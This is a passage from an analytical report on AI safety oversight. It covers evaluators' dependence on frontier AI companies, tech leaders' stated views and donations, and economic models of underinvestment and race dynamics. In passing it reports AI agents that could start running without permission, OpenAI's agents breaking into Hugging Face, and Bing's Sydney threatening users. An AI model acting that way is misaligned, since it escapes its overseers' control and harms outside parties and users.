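Zvi welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argued that they fall well short of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, can talk only to certain people, and don't have the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers OpenAI had fired in October also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of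 the three believe OpenAI fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, employees who have seen colleagues dismissed may be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

### Dependence on the companies

Many critics doubt that evaluators can judge companies whose cooperation they need. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Without such laws, an evaluator that is too critical may not be invited back.

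METR tries to stay independent partly by limiting whose money it takes. It doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, or donations from employees of frontier companies. Most of its money comes from private donors and foundations, and Britain's AI Security Institute also funds it. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest and gives METR an advantage over Accenture. But METR still depends on the companies for access and free tokens, and it has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

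METR was unusually frank about how its arrangements with companies affected its Frontier Risk Report. It let each company leave the project silently at any point before the company approved the use of its information. METR challenged redactions only when they seemed important, and removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers each time. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could neither firmly defend nor connect closely to its main conclusions. METR still stands by the report and stresses that no company had the right to approve it.

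That defence is fairly strong for the published findings. METR reported that agents at the leading companies could plausibly start running without permission, which no company would have wanted to publicise. The defence is weaker for unpublished findings, because a company with worse results could have withdrawn without anyone knowing.

Evaluators have since gained some leverage. In the months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic both needed credible outsiders to vouch for them. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open in its negotiations with evaluators, and METR gained the explicit right to dispute Anthropic's redactions in public. A month later, OpenAI gave METR a much narrower assignment, though it needed credibility at least as badly.

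## What leading technology figures say and what they fund

Much of the money behind the outside groups came from technology fortunes. A rich founder can fund a nonprofit to do the work, so any test of the complaint about the industry's leaders has to include what they give as well as what their companies do. Personal gifts are in one way better evidence of concern than company spending, because the donor doesn't get a better product in return. But rich people don't have to disclose their gifts, and several have promised far more than they have paid.

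### Early gifts

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was one of the first large donors. In 2006 he began matching other people's donations to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and over the next decade he and his foundation gave it more than $1 million. Tallinn also gave to MIRI, then helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. He still funds the field. By 2025, Thiel had begun to publicly attack Yudkowsky for wanting to hold technology back.

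In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, probably the largest gift for AI safety up to then. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave it another $1 million, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, many of them at universities.

When OpenAI was founded that December, Musk, Altman, Thiel and other backers announced a much larger commitment of $1 billion. OpenAI later reported that its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or about 13% of the amount promised. OpenAI published these figures during a dispute with Musk, so its figure for his share warrants some caution. Backers may also have given less partly because OpenAI began raising money from investors in 2019 and no longer depended on donors.

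In 2017, Open Philanthropy, which gave away Moskovitz and Tuna's money, granted OpenAI another $30 million over three years. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership that included a seat on OpenAI's board, from which it hoped to influence how the company handled risk. Tuna told Forbes India that the couple backed such labs "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money".

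It isn't clear that any of the money given to OpenAI should count as spending on catastrophic risk. The donors gave partly out of concern about safety, but OpenAI used much of the money to make AI more capable. Musk's early giving totals $10 million without OpenAI and up to $55 million with it.

### The 2023 extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran the three leading frontier AI companies, signed it. So did Bill Gates, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer.

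Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun did not sign. Musk had signed a more demanding letter in March from the Future of Life Institute, which asked companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He also set up xAI that month.

In the May 2023 statement, people who were building the technology called its danger serious, but the statement didn't commit them to spending anything. Finding out what they did about it requires looking at what they funded.

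### Moskovitz and Tuna

Moskovitz and Tuna are the best-documented large donors. Tuna compares AI to nuclear power. She thinks better early regulation could have prevented nuclear accidents and decades of stagnation in the American industry. She told Forbes India that companies face "immense competitive pressure" to move quickly, so managing the risks requires coordination between companies and between countries.

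The couple had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025, including more than $600 million in that fiscal year. They had about $21 billion left, roughly half of it already in their private foundation. Most of their giving goes through Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* says Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion to all causes since 2014. That figure is a year newer and may include other donors' money and grants not yet paid.

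AI safety accounts for a small part of each total, and the largest share of the couple's own giving has gone to global health. McAleese, who made the staff counts, estimated in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety, or 12% of its giving up to then. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mostly funds health programmes in poor countries, to $1 billion.

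Even a small part of Coefficient's giving can pay for most of a nonprofit's work. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which reports on the field and discloses this funding when it writes about the foundation.

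Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. In November 2025, Forbes India reported an estimate that the stake was worth $500 million, and Anthropic's value has since risen several times over. The couple had moved the stake into a nonprofit early in 2025 so that any large profit would go to charity and nobody could suspect them of a conflict of interest. They can't get richer from it now, but the money available for their causes still depends on how well Anthropic does.

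### Tallinn, Buterin and Schmidt

Tallinn's record of keeping his funding promises is unusually well documented. He says he funded $51 million in grants in 2024, mostly for groups working on AI, after promising at least $42 million. That is about five times what the Frontier Model Forum announced for its AI Safety Fund. He also led the 2021 funding round in which Moskovitz bought his stake in Anthropic, so he too has helped fund technology he considers dangerous.

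Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the largest single gift. He has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at about 10%. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that the institute valued at about $665 million. That value depended on the market for a cryptocurrency created as a joke, and the institute also works on nuclear weapons and other dangers. Still, it was more than ten times what Tallinn gave in 2024.

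Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned in 2023 that AI could leave many people "harmed or killed". In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences, which he founded with his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 research projects on AI safety. That is less than a thousandth of Schmidt's fortune of tens of billions of dollars. The couple also fund AI2050, an earlier five-year, $125 million programme that covers many subjects besides safety.

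### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's leaders have promised far more than any of these donors. Dario Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In the January 2026 essay that mentioned the pledge, Amodei criticised rich people in technology who had adopted a "cynical and nihilistic attitude" to philanthropy, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, Amodei (2026) worried that a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

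The pledge has grown with the value of Anthropic's shares, without the founders promising a larger part of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that it was worth $37.8 billion in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. KSL reports that it was worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock-market flotation on 19 November. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* soon put it at about $150 billion.

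The flotation had not led to any grants from the pledge by the end of November. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reported ten days after the flotation that the founders had not yet distributed any money. Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give, according to World Journal. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a children's savings programme unrelated to AI risk.

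Ten days is too short to judge the founders' sincerity. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and founders usually face similar restrictions after a company goes public. Some founders also have a long record of smaller pledges. As a student in 2010, Amodei joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Takvim counts at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees among Giving What We Can's members.

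The founders can also keep the pledge without giving up control of Anthropic. Through a company they own together, they hold a special share that brings their combined vote to 50.1%. Each founder can give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the special share is voted. This removes the fear of losing the company, a common reason for breaking such a pledge.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the money will go to catastrophic AI risk. Amodei presented the pledge as part of a duty to help society cope with AI's economic effects. But many of Anthropic's staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. AI safety is one of its main causes. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival labs combined.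 The movement also supports animal welfare and global health, so some of the money may go to those causes instead.

Even a small part of the pledge would greatly increase the field's funding. One percent of it would be worth about $1.1 billion at the flotation price, almost 16 times what METR raised in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Anthropic has separately promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, worth about $75 billion at the flotation's $1.5 trillion valuation. Its main example so far of how the fund might be used is to help people whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* notes that, unlike a private foundation, it doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the plan but said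 he would not get too excited before seeing "some evidence of what's actually happening", according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If that money arrives, outside scrutiny of AI companies will depend even more on their share prices. Stan points out that a fall in the companies' value would then shrink the budgets of the groups that check them. An evaluator would also find it awkward to publish a result that might cut the value of its donors' shares by billions of dollars.

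The field has already lost one donor whose wealth was mostly on paper. In 2022 the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said it might give away up to $1 billion that year, with AI risk among its priorities. It had committed about $160 million when FTX collapsed in November, and many of the groups it supported never received all the money they had been promised. A charity that hired staff today because of the Anthropic founders' pledge would be taking a similar risk, though the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic is a real business with large revenues.

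### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, already owns its OpenAI shares outright. It had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost all of this is OpenAI stock and rights to more of it. Altman sits on the foundation's board but does not personally own any of these assets.

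The foundation's giving was tiny until 2026. The table compares its grants with the amounts that clearly went to AI risk.

| Period | Grants | Clearly for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.6 million paid | $1.95 million |
| 2025 | About $41 million awarded | Little, if any |
| About April to early December 2026 | $1 billion approved, several hundred million paid | No separate total published |

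The 2024 figure for AI risk consists of $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for research at Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025, $40.5 million went to 208 community nonprofits, so only about $500,000 can have been left for everything else.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" but gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it promised to grant at least $1 billion over the following year. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that by early December the foundation had approved that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars.

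Only part of the $1 billion addresses catastrophic risk. The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников* reported in May that the foundation had set aside $250 million to help workers and economies adapt to AI. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, including arts groups and news outlets. If both sums come out of the $1 billion, at most $700 million is left for AI resilience and disease research combined.

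The resilience programme, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers the safety of AI models and preparation for biological threats, which bear directly on catastrophic risk, but also the protection of young users. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and has worked on alignment for most of his career, joined the foundation's board in September 2026, which is an encouraging sign.

A billion dollars is far more than any other donor has recently given to these causes, but only 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it isn't legally a private foundation. It also can't spend shares in an unlisted company as easily as cash, though that excuse will weaken once OpenAI goes public.

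### Altman, Musk and Gates

Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but he is not known to have personally given money to research on catastrophic AI risk. His best-known gift went to a study meant to show how people might live if AI took their jobs. Observer reports that he contributed $14 million to the $60 million study, which gave about a thousand people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. In 2024 he joined the Giving Pledge, whose members promise to give away at least half their wealth. He said he would support technology that "helps create abundance for people", according to The Independent's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joins Giving Pledge*.

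When the New Yorker asked Altman why so many safety researchers had left OpenAI, he said his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI-safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This answer makes a dispute about decisions, such as denying compute to the Superalignment team, sound like a clash of personalities, though he may well be right that he and the researchers think differently. Altman has also said he changes his mind because the field changes so fast, which is reasonable for a scientist but a problem for employees who rely on his promises.

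Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 20%. In 2015 he gave $10 million, a large part of AI safety funding at the time. No later gift on that scale is well documented, though he has since become the world's richest person. Most of his recent effort has gone into building xAI, the American AI company with the least evidence of a safety team. When Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund, he suggested giving the shares directly to the public instead.

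Gates is another signatory who gives mostly to other causes. He wrote in 2015 that he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned about superintelligence, and in 2023 he called AI's risks real but manageable. His foundation concentrates on global health and poverty, and its programmes with Anthropic use AI for those purposes. He has made no known gift aimed at preventing loss of control of AI. His foundation does fund pandemic prevention, which would also help against a virus designed with AI.

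Musk, Gates, Zuckerberg, Moskovitz and Tuna have all signed the Giving Pledge, but signing is weak evidence of how quickly they will give. The combined wealth of the pledge's original American members rose 283% in 15 years, according to an Institute for Policy Studies study cited in Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025). Much of what those members gave went to private foundations, which can hold it for decades.

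### Bezos, Page and Brin

Jeff Bezos said in 2023 that AI was much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. His largest philanthropic commitment is $10 billion for climate and nature. Sergey Brin told Google's shareholders in 2018 that powerful AI raised serious questions, including about safety. He later returned to the company to help build its Gemini models. As a donor, he is best known for funding Parkinson's disease research, to which he has given more than $1 billion.

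Larry Page rarely speaks in public, and his view is known mainly from Musk, who is not a neutral source. Musk says Page once called him a "speciesist" for worrying that machines might replace people.

None of the three has made a well-known donation to reduce catastrophic AI risk, but that is weak evidence about what they have done. Page's foundation, for example, has sent large sums to donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor recommend grants without the public learning where the money went.

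### The sceptics' reasons

Some leaders don't fund work on catastrophic AI risk because they think it is small or that engineers can handle it as they go. Huang told Ezra Klein in September 2026 that fears of AI's existential threats were a "distraction" that was "not grounded on science" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). He said this days after Amodei had called for slower progress. The same month, he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

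Huang's position is more careful than the zero suggests. He thinks a company shouldn't ship a product before it is ready, and that if labs insist they can't control their products, "we have to shut the labs down". In August he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt things were out of control. The later remarks are compatible with this if Huang doesn't believe the labs are losing control, though Dina sees them as a hardening. He wants the United States to go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

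The weak point in Huang's position is his certainty, because nobody has a method that could show the risk to be zero. Musk has no method that yields 20% either. Huang also sells chips, which customers would need less urgently if AI development slowed, although that doesn't make him wrong. He and his wife Lori donate computing capacity to scientists and universities, and some of it may be used for safety research.

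Zuckerberg called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible" in 2017. In September 2026 he suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. If each company holds back its own unsafe models, a general slowdown would only delay the safe ones. This argument works only if every company is as careful as Meta says it was, including those that think a rival is about to overtake them. Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan have put their philanthropy mainly into disease research, and have made no known gifts to reduce catastrophic AI risk.

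LeCun, who has since left Meta to start his own AI company, makes the most developed technical case for doubting catastrophic AI risk. He argues that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world or plan well. He also thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, which people got from evolution. He expects engineers to make advanced AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. In 2023 he called the idea that AI might take over the world "preposterously ridiculous".

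If LeCun is right about language models, it makes sense to spend less now on controlling superhuman ones. His argument applies less well to catastrophes that don't require human-level intelligence. A model could help someone make a biological weapon without understanding the physical world as a person does, and OpenAI's agents didn't need a wish to dominate to break into Hugging Face. LeCun's new company is developing a different kind of AI, so he stands to gain if language models are a dead end.

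It would be unfair to call these three hypocrites for not giving, because someone who honestly thinks the risk is close to zero should spend the money on malaria or cancer. Critics would have to argue that they are wrong about the risk from AI, and a list of donations can't settle that.

### Whether concern goes with giving

The table lists the most relevant gifts and pledges. "None found" means only that we found no well-documented personal gift for catastrophic AI risk.

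| Person | Stated view of the risk | Money and date |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | About a 10% chance of extinction | Cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million, 2021 |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Serious; needs coordination across companies and countries | About $336 million by 2023; $36 million grant to Redwood since |
| Jaan Tallinn | Serious; signed the 2023 statement | $51 million in 2024, mostly for AI |
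| Elon Musk | 10% to 20% chance that AI destroys humanity | $10 million, 2015; less than $45 million more to OpenAI |
| Eric Schmidt | AI could kill many people | $10 million announced, 2025 |
| Peter Thiel | Funded early research; now attacks calls to slow AI | More than $1 million to MIRI, from 2006 |
| Dario Amodei and co-founders | AI agents could soon cause catastrophic damage (Amodei) | 80% of wealth pledged, 2026; no grants by late November; share for AI risk not set |
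| Sam Altman | Signed the 2023 statement | None found |
| Bill Gates | Signed the 2023 statement; calls the risks manageable | None found |
| Mark Zuckerberg | No need for an industry-wide slowdown | None found |
| Jensen Huang | No chance that AI ends the world by 2030 | None found |
| Yann LeCun | Fears of a takeover are ridiculous | None found |
| Jeff Bezos | AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it | None found |
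| Sergey Brin | AI raises serious safety questions | None found |
| Larry Page | Known mainly from Musk's account | None found |

Technology leaders' stated concern about catastrophic AI risk is only loosely related to how much they give to reduce it. The large donors all took the risk seriously when they gave, and none of the sceptics is known to have given. But several people who call the risk grave aren't known to have given either, and Musk's giving has not kept pace with his fortune or his warnings.

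What technology leaders fund seems to depend about as much on their jobs as on their opinions. Buterin, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna don't run frontier AI companies, so donating is the most obvious way for them to act on their concern. Amodei and Altman can argue, with some justification, that they act through their companies. Even the lowest estimate of Anthropic's safety compute for half a year, about $215 million, is more than four times what Tallinn gave in all of 2024. But that money comes from investors and customers, and it pays for research that Anthropic chooses and controls. The founders could use their own shares to fund work that Anthropic would never commission, including work by its critics.

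## Why companies spend what they do on safety

A company pays for safety work with its investors' and customers' money, but a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. Economists use the term "externality" for harm that a company causes but doesn't pay for, such as factory pollution. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

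### An invented example

Suppose four firms build frontier AI. Each adds 0.025·e^(−x) to the probability of a catastrophe, where x is its safety spending in billions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing adds 2.5 percentage points, and each billion it spends removes about 63% of the risk it still adds. A catastrophe would cost society $10,000 billion, of which the owners of each firm would lose $1,000 billion.

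For society, a firm should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. If the firm spends x billion dollars, the expected loss is $10,000 billion times 0.025·e^(−x), or 250·e^(−x) billion dollars. Each extra dollar reduces this loss by 250·e^(−x) dollars, so the best x solves 250·e^(−x) = 1, which gives about $5.5 billion. The owners count only their own loss of $1,000 billion, so they solve 25·e^(−x) = 1 and spend about $3.2 billion.

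Competition can push spending lower still. Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and delays a new model by two weeks, during which the firm loses $90 million of business to rivals. The test then costs the firm $100 million in total, or ten dollars for each dollar it spends on safety. If all safety work were like this, the owners would spend about $0.9 billion, the solution to 25·e^(−x) = 10.

| Whose losses count | Spending per firm | Risk from all four firms | Society's expected loss |
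|---|---|---|---|
| Society's | $5.5 billion | 0.04% | $4 billion |
| The owners', without a race | $3.2 billion | 0.4% | $40 billion |
| The owners', in a race | $0.9 billion | 4% | $400 billion |

Moving from the last row to the first would cost the four firms about $18 billion in direct spending and prevent almost $400 billion of expected loss. The owners in the example underspend because most of the benefit would go to other people while much of the cost would fall on them, not because they are reckless or misjudge the size of the risk.

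The result depends most on how much risk a given amount of safety spending removes, which nobody knows. In the example, the first billion dollars removes most of the risk, so even selfish owners find it worth spending. If the same reduction took $50 billion, the owners' first dollar would save them only 50 cents, and they would spend nothing, even without a race. The best amount for society would still be about $80 billion per firm.

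Safety spending also depends on how risky the owners believe their firm is. In the race, they would spend nothing on safety if they thought the firm's starting risk was below 1% instead of 2.5%.

The example also assumes that losing a lead costs the firm but not society, because one firm's lost sales are mostly another's gain. But society also loses if the delay keeps a useful medical tool from patients. If each dollar spent on safety also cost society two dollars in lost benefits, the best amount to spend would fall from $5.5 billion to about $4.4 billion.

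Finally, each firm ignores what a catastrophe would cost the other firms' owners. If the four acted together, they would count $4,000 billion of losses, and each would spend about $4.6 billion. An agreement binding all four would also remove much of the fear of losing a lead.

The $1,000 billion is realistic, since Anthropic's flotation valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The $10,000 billion is too low for the worst catastrophes, because the world economy produces more than ten times as much every year. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate by Chad Jones, an economist who has since joined the industry, that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic AI risk, or roughly $300 billion a year for the United States alone.

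*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much risk of extinction society should accept in return for AI's benefits. Even if AI brought economic growth of 30% a year, the paper finds that, with moderate aversion to risk, advanced AI would be worth developing only if the one-off chance of extinction were below 0.28%. It calls the current underinvestment in safety "colossal". These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how people value the future, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for current spending to look sufficient.

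### Why a race reduces safety

The example assumed that safety work makes a firm lose its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much competing teams would cut back on safety to win.

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

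A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the "enmity" between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing only its own safety level. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s·e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e·n), so doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

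Armstrong and his colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with a maximum capability of 2 and the highest enmity (e = 1).

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
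| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The percentages depend on arbitrary inputs, but the pattern is informative. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows, so a close race is especially dangerous, and extra teams make one more likely. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner will probably be strong enough not to cut corners.

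The model above has each team choose its safety level once, but companies make such choices repeatedly and can respond to their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain in this second model, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds. The first model is therefore not enough to conclude that AI companies should keep their progress secret.

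Fudenberg and Koh also find that purely selfish firms may slow down. Firms race when the risk of disaster is low, but racing stops being an equilibrium when the risk is high enough, because each firm has too much to lose. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. This result is more hopeful than the 2013 model's, but it requires firms to recognise that the danger is high, which is difficult when nobody has seen a comparable disaster.

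More competitors generally make matters worse in the newer models too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects a net loss on average, because a firm that dropped out would still face the danger created by the others. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, identify an opposing effect: a firm may hold back its product to learn from a rival's mistakes. That makes sense for faults that show up in use, but it is a poor way to deal with faults that could cause a catastrophe.

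In the invented example, the externality and the race reduce spending equally, but only because each involves a factor of ten. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two with a more detailed model. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for 44% to 65% of the extra risk from racing, depending on how dangerous the model assumes AI to be, and the externality accounts for the rest. One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow down only partly.

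A company has less reason to refuse business that it expects a rival to take. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

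Other industries also offer some support for the theory. Early airlines had thin profit margins and sometimes cut corners on safety to keep fares low, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The report also noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) has since tested how people behave in a simple AI race. The experiment paired up more than 300 people, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

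Players took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The best predictor was whether the opponent had just made an unsafe choice. Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind made players less careful was weaker. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Executives may not behave like players in a game. They also have less reason to be careful, because players bore all the losses from their own risks and executives would not.

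### What pushes spending up

Real safety work doesn't always cost ten times its price, and some of it, such as RLHF, more than pays for itself. Companies also have good commercial reasons to make models robust. A hospital won't use a surgical robot that fails whenever something unexpected happens. An unreliable model hurt Microsoft in 2023, when its Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users.

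Business customers add to the pressure on AI companies to make their models safer, because some accidents harm those customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use an AI chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency therefore wants a safer model, partly because having one can help it win customers from other agencies.

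In Tsoy's model, this competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The company that supplies their AI may spend too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit of making it safer. But Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk, and the argument doesn't extend to it very well. A travel agency will pay to avoid an embarrassing refund dispute, but it has much less reason to pay for research that prevents someone elsewhere from making a biological weapon.

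Regulation can create demand for work that customers wouldn't pay for. The European Union's AI Act requires certain developers to test their models, which gives companies a reason to develop good tests. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may also have a reason to develop easy ones. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argued that the commercial race will make it harder and harder to work on the risk of AI acting against people's wishes, and that only legislation can solve this.

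Legal liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which is the textbook remedy for an externality. It works poorly for the largest harms because a company can't pay more than it is worth. In the invented example, a court could take everything the owners had and still leave $9,000 billion of society's losses unpaid. The owners would lose their company in the catastrophe anyway, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't make them much more cautious.

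Liability should help more with smaller disasters, although it can also discourage research. If a company's own experiments show that its models can be deceptive, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent after an accident.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes making frontier companies insure against catastrophic risks. Insurers would require minimum precautions. Because no insurer could cover a loss of $10 trillion, the benefit would have to come from those precautions. That benefit would depend on whether insurers could assess the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

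Reputation gives companies another reason to spend on safety. A company could lose its users' trust after a serious accident, which might matter more over several years than a short-term lead. But an accident hurts a company's reputation only if people find out who was responsible, so reputation is a stronger motive for preventing a chatbot from insulting customers than for preventing a disaster caused by several companies' systems interacting.

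### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company makes responsible practices attractive enough for its competitors to copy. He says many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

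This account of recruitment is plausible because frontier companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. A candidate with three offers can influence company policy in a way that a member of the public can't. That influence should be strongest when good researchers are scarce, and could weaken if AI agents take over much of their work.

Some of what companies have done fits the theory of a race to the top. Anthropic published its policy for handling severe risks in September 2023, and by August 2025 eleven other companies had one. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators. But governments were asking for such policies too, and OpenAI needed to restore trust after the Hugging Face attack. xAI has a policy but shows little sign of having a safety team. A race to the top probably works best for practices that are visible and cheap to copy.

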